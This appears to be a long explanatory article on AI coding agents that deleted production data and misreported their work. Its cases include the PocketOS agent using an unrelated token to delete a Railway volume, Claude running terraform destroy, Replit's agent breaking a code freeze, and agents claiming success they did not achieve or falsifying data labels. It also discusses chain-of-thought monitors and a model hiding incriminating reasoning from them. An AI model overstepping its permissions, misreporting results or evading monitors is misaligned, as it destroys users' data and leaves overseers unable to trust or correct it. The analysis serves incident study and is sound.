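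After some commands failed, the agent reported that its shell could no longer find git. It treated this as a problem with `PATH`, the environment variable that lists where to look for programs, and started searching for git elsewhere. The user later concluded that git was missing because the deletion was already under way. If so, the agent mistook evidence of the damage for a wrong setting. When the user restarted the computer, free space on drive D had grown from about 180 GB to 420 GB. Four recovery programs failed to restore most of the files in usable form.

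People have a reason to turn off a safeguard that interferes with ordinary work. In this case, the user had turned on full access because Codex could not create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts.

In the same thread, an Australian user reported a similar loss on 7 March 2026, also with GPT-5.4 and full access. The project looked empty, and files were missing from the desktop and several other folders. The two reports make a Codex fault on Windows plausible, but neither user identified the command that deleted the files. Because folders had been moved in the 240 GB case, links might have been the problem, but the user doesn't say how they were set up or show that the agent followed one.

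### A deletion that Claude Code didn't cause

Later that month, another developer blamed Claude Code for a loss that turned out to have a different cause. In a bug report, the developer said the program was wiping uncommitted work from a git repository every ten minutes. It was supposedly running `git fetch origin`, which downloads the latest version from the shared server, followed by `git reset --hard origin/main`, which makes the local files match that version. A hard reset discards uncommitted changes to tracked files.

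Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, repeated the claim as fact and called the evidence "thorough". It did look convincing:

- Git's own log showed more than 95 resets at exact ten-minute intervals.
- The developer could change a file, wait, and watch the change disappear.
- Lock files appeared in the repository at the moment of each reset.
- Monitoring found no separate git program running, only Claude Code.
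- Claude Code's compiled program contained functions for fetching from a server.

The first three observations show that something was resetting the repository, but not what. The monitoring was meant to identify it, but checked for running programs only every tenth of a second, and a commenter pointed out that a git command can start and finish between two checks. Also, a program that can fetch from a server may not be the one that did. Claude Code was an obvious program to suspect because it was open in the repository and other users had seen it run destructive git commands.

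An engineer posting as Jarred (apparently Jarred Sumner, who led the Bun port at Anthropic) looked into the report and replied that Claude Code had no code that ran this command by itself. He thought the developer had probably asked Claude to repeat a task every ten minutes, but that was also wrong. The developer then traced the resets to a tool of their own, running on the same machine for testing. When set to use a local folder, the tool reset that folder to match the server each time it checked for updates.

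Bob's post had meanwhile explained why Anthropic might have built such a feature and how it should have designed it. The feature didn't exist.

The same mistake is possible in the other cases. When files disappear while an agent is working, it is reasonable to suspect the agent, but another program that the user has forgotten about may have deleted them. A record of the agent issuing the deletion is much stronger evidence than the timing. The December case has such a record, the command with `~/`, if the user reported it accurately. The Codex reports on Windows and the press accounts of the junction story don't. The public hasn't seen the commands in the GPT-5.6 Sol case, but OpenAI investigated and accepted that its model was responsible, which it had little reason to do if the evidence suggested another cause.

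### Valid commands with the wrong target

In most of these deletions, as far as anyone can reconstruct them, the command was valid and the path it named existed, so the shell ran it. The agent was also running with the user's permissions, which allowed it to delete the user's files.

As with the architect's `build` folder, checking that a path exists doesn't show that it is safe to delete. An agent can write `$HOME` instead of the intended `/tmp/trial`, or delete an apparent test folder that leads to live data. Neither mistake produces an error message, so both go unnoticed until someone looks for the missing files.

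A short check would have exposed several of the wrong targets. Printing `$HOME` shows where it points, and the Windows `dir` command labels junctions and shows where they lead. But an agent that has just set `HOME` to a temporary folder has little reason to print it, and people skip such checks for the same reason. To catch the error, the agent or another part of the system has to check the target before every deletion, including those the agent thinks are safe.

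Agents sometimes notice that they have deleted the wrong thing. In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's case, a programmer posted part of a session in which Claude set out to remove one unused function and instead deleted the whole file, `main.rs`. Claude wrote that it had made a mistake and ran `jj undo`, which reverses the last operation in the version-control program Jujutsu. The programmer said this was the wrong command for restoring a file. The command worked anyway, because Claude had instructions to commit after every terminal command and had saved the file just before deleting it.

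## How agents have destroyed live databases and services

A company's live database is harder for an agent to inspect than a folder, where it can list and open the files. The database usually runs on rented machines in a data centre, and the agent reaches it through the cloud provider's API, the set of requests that the provider accepts from other programs. Whether something there is safe to delete often depends on facts that the agent hasn't read.

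Like a database password, a resource's ID may not show the agent whether the resource belongs to staging or production, because providers often identify storage by long random codes that look alike. An API token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password, often doesn't show what it permits, so a token created for a minor task can look the same as one that can delete everything. If the provider deletes the backups along with the database, a mistake that seems easy to reverse may be permanent.

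In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab points out that a person knows production and staging mean different things even when the API treats them the same, but an agent often doesn't. He works for Railway, a cloud provider that had just dealt with such a case.

Reviewers sometimes catch these errors in time. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, which reviews code, described one such case. An AI assistant had written code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. Loker said the code would have taken down the production database.

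### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page. PocketOS was using the Cursor editor's agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login details didn't match. He doesn't say what the task was. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

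The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent sent the token and the volume's ID to Railway in a single `volumeDelete` request. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups that PocketOS could see were gone.

In the notation for hallucinated tool calls, the conditions φ(a) for this request include the following:

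| Condition | True? | Would the request have failed if it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| The token permits deletion | Yes | Yes |
| A volume with this code exists | Yes | Yes |
| The volume belongs only to staging | No | No |
| Nobody needs the data on it | No | No |

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is the evidence for the agent's false belief about staging. It is weak evidence, like Gemini's apology to Gupta, but it fits the task the agent was doing. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the code of a production volume.

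Crane also writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers can create a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and can limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

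A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed a token that could only manage web addresses, and none of those three types is limited to a particular operation. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

If someone had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. So an agent that had read about the 48-hour window could still have been wrong about what its API request would do. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

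Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they date from different times. Crane published his post on the Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the latest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy, and Crane spent the day helping the car rental companies that were its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. People were already arriving to collect cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) describes this manual rebuilding, but the recovery continued afterwards.

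On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), he said the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, found out. By then the data had been missing for about two days. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. Crane's announcement confirms that data was recovered but not that all of it was, so the evidence for a full recovery is Railway's own statement.

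Railway evidently had a copy that PocketOS couldn't see. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the API request had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which set of backups Railway used.

### Grigorev and the state file

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev lost the live system behind DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, networks and databases.

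A Terraform user writes a configuration, a set of text files that describe the cloud resources that should exist, and Terraform has the cloud provider create them. Terraform records the results in a state file, which links each item in the configuration to a real resource. If an item isn't in the state file, Terraform treats it as not yet created, even if it is running in the cloud.

Let C be the set of resources in the configuration and S the set in the state file. Leaving aside changes to existing resources, the main commands work like this:

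- `terraform plan` proposes to create C \ S (everything in C that isn't in S) and to delete S \ C.
- `terraform apply` carries out such a plan.
- `terraform destroy` deletes everything in S.

Suppose the configuration describes a course database, which already exists, and a new website, which doesn't.

| State file | S | `plan` proposes to create | `destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Course database | New website | Course database |
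| Missing | Nothing | Second course database, new website | Nothing |
| New one, after `apply` with the file missing | Second course database, new website | Nothing | Second course database, new website |
| Correct one, copied back over the new one | Course database | New website | Course database |

In the third row, `terraform destroy` is a reasonable way to remove the unwanted duplicates, but in the fourth it deletes the original database and leaves the duplicates running.

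Something close to this happened to Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata and describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He says he wanted to host a second website on his existing infrastructure. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He began the work on 26 February 2026 on a new laptop and had left the state file on his old one.

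In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that Claude ran `terraform plan` and the plan listed about a hundred resources to create, when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had started `terraform apply` before he could object. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. Claude correctly explained that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

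Grigorev then told Claude to remove only the new resources, leave production alone and show him a list first. Claude began deleting the duplicates through AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the correct state file from his old laptop and told Claude to use it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

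When some of the duplicates were awkward to remove, Claude suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner method. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the rest of the live system.

The deletion happened because Claude used the correct file, once it was restored, as if it listed only the new resources. Claude had just unpacked that file, so it had the information it needed to avoid the error. Without a published log, we can't tell whether it missed that the file had been replaced or failed to work out what the replacement meant. Nolan blames a setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation about what was safe to delete. That mistake started the trouble, but the missing file only led Terraform to create duplicates.

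Grigorev saw the deletion command coming and let it run. In his post, he says it looked logical, and in the interview he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it". He shared Claude's false belief, so a permission prompt might not have prevented the deletion unless it had shown what the command would delete. Terraform normally prints that list and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev mentions in his timeline the auto-approve option, which skips the wait.

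Claude also had more access than it needed to clean up duplicates, since it could delete production with the same credentials. Grigorev made this worse by keeping development and production in one state file, so a single command covered both. The database had no deletion protection. He expected to restore it from the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic backups together with the database, which he hadn't known could happen. Terraform has a setting that keeps these backups.

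His support plan didn't let him report a technical fault, so he upgraded, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff replied in 40 minutes and found a copy of the database that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He writes that without that copy, the records of the older courses would have been lost permanently.

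### The outages at Amazon

Crane and Grigorev publicly explained what went wrong. Most of the detail about Amazon's incidents comes from Financial Times reporting based on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon disputes much of it.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system the previous December. According to GeekWire's summary, the report cited four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder writes that, according to the same report, Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions and the company didn't require a second person to review their changes.

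Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", namely a misconfigured role (a set of AWS permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. The region was in mainland China. Amazon also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It added mandatory peer review for access to production.

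Amazon and the unnamed sources agree that a service failed, that an AI tool played some part and that somebody had too much access. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". The claims that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro decided to delete the environment come from the unnamed sources. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" and doesn't mention what Kiro did.

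Nobody has shown that Kiro misjudged the environment it deleted. Engineers sometimes delete and rebuild an environment on purpose, and Kiro may have correctly identified the one it was deleting. It may have underestimated how long the rebuild would take, or mistaken a live system for a disposable one, but no public log shows whether it did either. The incident is better evidence about permissions than about agents' misjudgments.

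The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. People sometimes confuse these events with the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

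Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, and one of them kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carries the Financial Times' account of a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

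Amazon answered that AI-written code caused none of the incidents discussed at the meeting, and that only one of them involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

Amazon's own explanation describes the same kind of false belief that coding agents got from outdated instruction files, but here a person made the change. Amazon adds that its systems let one engineer's error affect more than it should have. The note's deleted wording is evidence that somebody at Amazon saw a wider pattern, but it was a draft rather than a finding, and outsiders can't check which earlier incidents it referred to.

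### Who is responsible

The PocketOS incident happened because several things went wrong together. If the agent had asked Crane first, he would presumably have refused. If the token had covered only web addresses, Railway would have rejected the request, and if the API had had the dashboard's 48-hour delay, Crane could have undone the deletion. Each was a cause, so identifying one doesn't make the others irrelevant.

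The PocketOS incident is also the best case for blaming the model and the company that trained it. Nobody asked the agent to delete anything. It looked for a credential outside its task and used it for something the credential's owner had never intended. Crane says that his project's rules and Cursor's own instructions both prohibited it from taking destructive steps on its own initiative. Most people would put at least some of the blame on a human contractor who found a key in an unrelated drawer and used it to empty a storeroom. Cooper similarly told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had made the request.

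Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that data losses caused by agents are failures of the tools the agents use, and that people ought to be able to delegate database work safely. The usual reply is that models make mistakes and other people have to plan for them. Madden's employer, Prisma, sells database tools and so stands to benefit from his argument, but it is still a good argument for safer tools, whether or not the model is also at fault.

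The maker of a coding tool can block a model's harmful commands before they reach the machine. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop actions destructive to production environments. He argues that written instructions are merely advice to a model, so they can't be the only protection. A company that advertises a safeguard bears some responsibility when customers rely on it and it fails. Replit's chief executive seemed to accept this when he apologised for his company's agent.

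However, Cursor may not have been able to tell that this volume was live. Its harness could have blocked any request containing the word `volumeDelete`, but that would also block deletions that users want. There is even less reason to blame the tool maker in Grigorev's case, because he had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts.

Cloud providers have better information, since they record what each token allows and which environment a volume belongs to. They can also protect every customer with one change, which is the strongest reason to hold them responsible. Upsun, a rival hosting company, quotes Cooper as saying in defence that "if you (or your agent) authenticate, and call delete, we will honor that request". Abdelwahab adds that customers' automated scripts have long relied on the API working this way. But Railway's own fix weakens this defence, because scripts can still request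 a deletion and the customer now has two days to reverse it. Railway made the change within days, so it could probably have made it before the accident.

The argument for holding users responsible is that they decide what an agent can reach and know best which data they must not lose. Grigorev blames himself for his data loss and says Claude shouldn't have been able to reach production. Gruntwork, which sells infrastructure tools, likewise argues that agents haven't changed who is responsible for an outage. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, criticises both Railway for its all-powerful tokens and PocketOS for keeping one in its files.

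This applies better to Grigorev than to Crane. Grigorev teaches Terraform, ignored a warning and could have checked the state file. Crane could have stored the token more carefully and kept a separate backup, but he says nothing on Railway's site indicated that the token could delete a volume, and Abdelwahab more or less concedes this.

Amazon is the tool maker, the cloud provider and the user, so calling the December outage user error moves the blame from its product to its engineers. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Amazon pushes its staff to use AI and then faults them for not supervising it. Engadget reports that managers set a target of 80% weekly use. Amazon is right that a misconfigured role could cause trouble with any tool, but the role only made the damage possible. If the unnamed sources are right, Kiro still chose to delete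 the environment. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame it.

The providers' rescues raise the question of who should look after backups. PocketOS and Grigorev recovered their data from copies they couldn't see and hadn't known they could rely on. Some customers now expect the same help. In the Railway forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS case and asked the company to search its disaster backups for another lost production database.

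## When the assistant misreports what it did

An agent's final message is often the only part of its work that the user reads. If that message is false, the original mistake stays in place and the user bases their next decision on the agent's false belief.

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to repair the rule that drops repeated refund requests, and then to pay the customers who received too little. The agent repairs the rule, but the payments fail. If the agent reports the failure, the developer can send the money that afternoon. But if it says that everyone has been paid, the developer closes the task and tells the customer with the cracked mugs to check her bank account for money that isn't there.

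An assistant can also do harm by wrongly reporting that data is lost. An owner who is told that the order history is gone for good may spend a week rebuilding it from emails despite having a working backup. A mistaken report can send people to the wrong place, as when Gemini CLI left Gupta looking for a folder that apparently didn't exist.

### Inventing and forgetting

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested nine language models on office tasks, such as organising files and scheduling events. The models wrote commands that sent requests to copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The researchers sorted the errors into 31 types, including inventing a state, an action or an outcome. Another type, the state-tracking error, covers forgetting. The coding examples below are made up.

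| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State hallucination | Inventing a fact about the system | "The backup is in `orders.sql`", when there is no such file |
| Action hallucination | Claiming an action that isn't in the record | "I ran the refund tests", when the trajectory contains no test command |
| Outcome hallucination | Claiming success despite evidence of failure | "The refund rule works now", when the last test run printed two failures |
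| State-tracking error | Forgetting a fact or an earlier action | "The rule is in `refund.py`", when the agent renamed that file twenty steps ago |

A report can contain several of these errors, but it can also be false without any of them, as when a rename fails silently and the agent reports that it happened.

One run shows how an outcome hallucination can develop. The task was to create a "hub", a kind of shared collection in Box, and add eight files to it. Box had added hubs to its API only in July 2025, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no documentation for them. It tried a different feature, called collections, and got back a response full of empty values. It listed the existing collections, found only one called "Favorites", and noted that this wasn't the one it needed. It nevertheless reported at the end that it had created the hub, added all eight files and verified the result. With the documentation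 in its prompt, the same model completed the task and checked the hub's contents before reporting.

Pysklo and colleagues could catch the false report because their benchmark ignores what the agent says. It copies the service's database tables before and after each run and compares them:

added = T_after \ T_before

deleted = T_before \ T_after

T_before is the set of records at the start, and T_after is the set at the end. A separate comparison finds records that changed. If the agent had created a hub, it would be in the first set.

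An assistant can also misreport its work because it forgot a step. In another run, an agent using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar, create several new ones and update their permissions. It did everything except delete the old calendar, then reported all the tasks complete.

The paper doesn't give separate rates for invented states, actions and outcomes. It groups them with three other types of hallucination, and reports at least one hallucination in 36.8% of 3,955 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest rate, at 12.3%, and Llama 4 Scout the highest, at 61.7%. The paper counts forgetting in a wider group of reasoning failures, which affected 53.6% of runs.

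The 36.8% can't be read as the rate of false reports to users, because it also includes details that an agent invented while working, such as a Slack channel ID that Gemini 3 Flash made up in its reasoning, which then caused an error. It also leaves out the false summary about the calendar if the judge treated that as a reasoning failure. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the nine models tested. None of the tasks involved developing software.

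### The Replit case

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run subscription software businesses. In July 2025 he spent more than a week building an app with Replit's agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, posting about it as he went. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows his posts in order. On 17 July, after running up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

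The next day he wrote that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (a check of one small part of a program). He then found that it had deleted his database.

Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his explicit permission, which he called a "code and action freeze". This was probably just an instruction in the conversation, since Lemkin complained that apps like Replit have no way to enforce a freeze. Fortune describes the freeze as a protective measure, which may suggest a technical lock.

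When Lemkin confronted the agent, it agreed that it had ignored the code freeze and destroyed the live data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's tally of the losses, "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies". The agent also wrote that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

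He kept using Replit, and on 20 July he wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. In a video, he said it had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, although he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central event. He wrote that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, which he called unacceptable. But much of the rest has weaker support:

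| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted production data | Masad's statement |
| It did so during a freeze | Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages; Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes |
| The data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | The agent's own message |
| It invented data and misreported a unit test | Lemkin's posts |
| It created 4,000 fictional people | Lemkin's video |
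| It said a rollback was impossible | Lemkin's account |
| The rollback worked | Lemkin's account, which fits Replit's documentation and Masad's statement about backups |

The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that "production" is the right word for the database of a quickly built trial project. The number of lost records comes from the agent, which, on Lemkin's account, had been making up data, though news stories often repeat it as an established fact. The agent may have read the number from an earlier query or invented it.

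The rollback claim is the clearest example of the second harm. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have abandoned the project or started rebuilding a database he could have restored. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, where the company had already explained that a rollback reverts database changes, and suggests he should have read it. Reading it would have helped, but Replit was selling the agent to people who wanted to build software by asking for it, and they could reasonably expect the agent to tell them correctly how to undo its work.

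Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because the agent was wrong. He more likely meant that the loss wasn't permanent than that nothing had been deleted, which would contradict Masad's statement.

Masad announced that Replit was beginning to separate development and production databases automatically, so that an agent experimenting with an app would no longer be working on its live data. Replit was also preparing staging environments and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change code. He pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from a backup with one click, and Replit promised to improve its rollbacks.

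These changes address the deletion and the freeze more directly than the false reports. The planning mode replaces an instruction the agent can ignore with a limit set by the platform. A restore button helps with false reports only indirectly, since a user who can see it doesn't have to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

### Measuring false reports

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, an early study of a model's false claims about its own actions. OpenAI's o3 could not run code in these tests, but it often told users that it had. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer. Transluce used another model to seek out this behaviour, so the study does not show how often ordinary users met it. OpenAI has since released several successors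 to o3.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of false claims by current models. For the coding test, OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke misleading final messages, such as false claims that the model had completed an action, had access to a tool, had checked its work or had a job still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims at four times the rate of GPT-6 Astra. In the other test, the model got a task that would normally need a web search but had no working search tool, and OpenAI measured how often its final message failed to mention this. Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's.

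These ratios suggest an improvement between two models released within months of each other. But users can't judge from them how far to trust a given report, because a fourfold difference could mean 40% versus 10% or 0.4% versus 0.1%. OpenAI also warns that the rates in the coding test are not meant to match ordinary use. It ran both tests without the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage this behaviour.

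A third exercise used more ordinary work, drawn from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given Codex. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Sol and Astra each produce a new one, with another language model simulating the results of their tool calls. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave a 1 or 2 to Astra's work in 13.62% of tasks and to Sol's in 19.46%. OpenAI says that low-severity misbehaviour includes overstating confidence and claiming too much success, but it also includes other behaviour, so false reports account for only part of these figures.

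The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the working text it generates before it acts or answers. This made the monitor better at catching an agent whose reasoning contradicts its report than one that is mistaken. If an agent wrongly reported a successful rename because `mv` returned zero, its chain of thought would show no sign of deception, but its user would be just as badly informed.

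### What a confession is worth

After an accident, users often ask the agent to explain its actions. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed. Both agents produced these explanations afterward, so they are not logs of what happened at the time.

The model generates an answer to the user's question as it would to any other message. It can read the commands and outputs still in its context window, but these show what the agent did, not why the model chose each command. Transluce pointed out that o3 also no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

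The user's question may also supply much of the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed with all of it, but the deletion, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze were already in the question. He then had the agent rate the severity of what it had done, and it answered 95 out of 100, with no scale to base the number on. Lemkin had earlier asked it for an apology email about other problems and found falsehoods or half-truths in that too.

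A model can misdescribe its own work even on a task as simple as addition. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model gave the correct answer, but when asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

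Models may still have some access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey artificially activated a concept inside a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That is a remarkable scientific result, but the rate is too low for an investigator to rely on a model's account of itself. Both studies used models that Anthropic has since replaced, and neither tested models' explanations of a long coding session.

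An assistant's explanation of its own mistake is most useful as a list of things to check. Fortune reports that Replit's agent said it had panicked in response to empty queries. Logs couldn't confirm the panic, but an investigator could use them to check whether the agent had run queries that returned nothing just before the deletion. If it had, the investigator could ask why a full database looked empty, which might reveal a fault unrelated to panic.

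The user can partly check "I guessed" in the same way. If the PocketOS agent ran no command to find out which environment the volume belonged to, it did act without checking, whatever the reason. A confession can also repeat accurate details from the transcript, such as a table's name or the command that deleted it, which can save the user from reading hundreds of steps. It is safer to ask for those details with a neutral question, such as "Which commands changed the database, and what did each return?", and compare the answer with the log.

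### Deception or confabulation

Lemkin accused Replit's agent of lying, and much of the coverage repeated the word. Anthropic research on honesty treats a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. The agent may instead have confabulated because it lacked the right fact, but the user would see the same false sentence in either case.

If "belief" is shorthand for how an agent behaves, we should expect a deceptive agent to act as if what it says is false. Suppose an agent tells the shop's developer that all the tests pass, but in the same session disables the one that fails. The agent is acting as if the test fails, so it is hard to explain its report as ignorance. An agent that says the tests pass and then publishes the new version may also be deceptive, but its actions are consistent with a sincere mistake.

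By this standard, the claim that a rollback was impossible looks more like confabulation. An agent trying to play down the deletion would have had good reason to say that a rollback could fix it, but this one told Lemkin that the damage was permanent, which made its conduct look worse. The misreported unit test is harder to judge, because a false pass makes the agent's work look better and the real result may have been in its transcript.

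A false report that makes the agent look good doesn't prove deception, because the message alone doesn't establish what the model took to be true. A model could learn to announce success whatever happened if the people or programs grading it during training reward messages that say the job is finished and can't always check them. OpenAI groups both of its tests of false claims under deception. It says that misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from overeagerness to finish the task and from reading the user's instructions too permissively.

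Changing the agent's information or instructions can help separate the two explanations. If false reports stop when the agent gets information it lacked, ignorance is a likely cause. If asking for honesty in the prompt is enough to stop them, the agent probably already had the correct information. Anthropic found that the best techniques it studied included prompts encouraging honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception.

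Pysklo and colleagues found that giving agents the relevant documentation reduced the share of runs with hallucinations by 21.2 percentage points. This seems to support confabulation as the explanation, but documentation also helps agents finish the job, which leaves them fewer failures to cover up.

The strongest evidence that a current model can report falsely when it is able to do better comes from Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI before the model's release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. The explanation didn't make the labelling easier, so Astra could evidently have labelled the data correctly without it. In some follow-up conversations,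 Astra also repeated its false claims to a human or withheld corrections. This is closer to deception than anything in the public record of the Replit case, although carelessness that disappears when the stakes are clear would produce similar numbers for the labels.

Apollo itself warns against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's low rate. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning included the possibility that it might be in a test, and models may behave better than usual when their reasoning includes that possibility.

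If an assistant wrote in its chain of thought that the tests fail and that it would tell the user otherwise, that would be more direct evidence of deliberate misreporting. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. So an innocent chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence of an honest mistake than the same text from Sol would be.

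Even a full transcript may not show whether the assistant deceived the user or made a mistake. In the Box run, Claude Haiku 4.5 noted that it had found the wrong collection and then told the user that everything was in place. Ignorance can't explain that report, but the model may have failed to connect what it had noted with its summary. Neither the Replit agent's reasoning nor its log is public. If the log showed the unit test failing just before the agent reported a pass, that would rule out ignorance there too. To show deception, the log would also have to contain a later step in which the agent treated the test as failing.

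## How often destructive errors happen and what reduces them

Coding agents have destroyed valuable data at PocketOS, Replit and elsewhere, but the public doesn't know how often this happens. The rate is the number of losses divided by the number of sessions, and the public knows neither number. If people reported 100 serious deletions in a year, for example, the rate would be one in 100,000 if agents ran 10 million sessions, or one in 10 million if they ran a billion.

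The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of losses. A founder with a large following who loses a database will probably post about it, but a company may keep quiet, and people can't report a deleted file they haven't noticed is missing. Some reports blame an agent for damage that another program did, as with the repository that was reset every ten minutes. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 Sol deletions as extremely rare but gave no figures, although it is better placed than anyone to estimate how often they happen.

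### A simulation of ordinary coding work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, comes closest to measuring how often destructive errors happen. Using a method it later applied to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and Sol each redo the last turn of its employees' coding sessions. The simulated tool results drew on a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool calls and results. To check the realism, OpenAI had Sol compare real trajectories with simulated ones and pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

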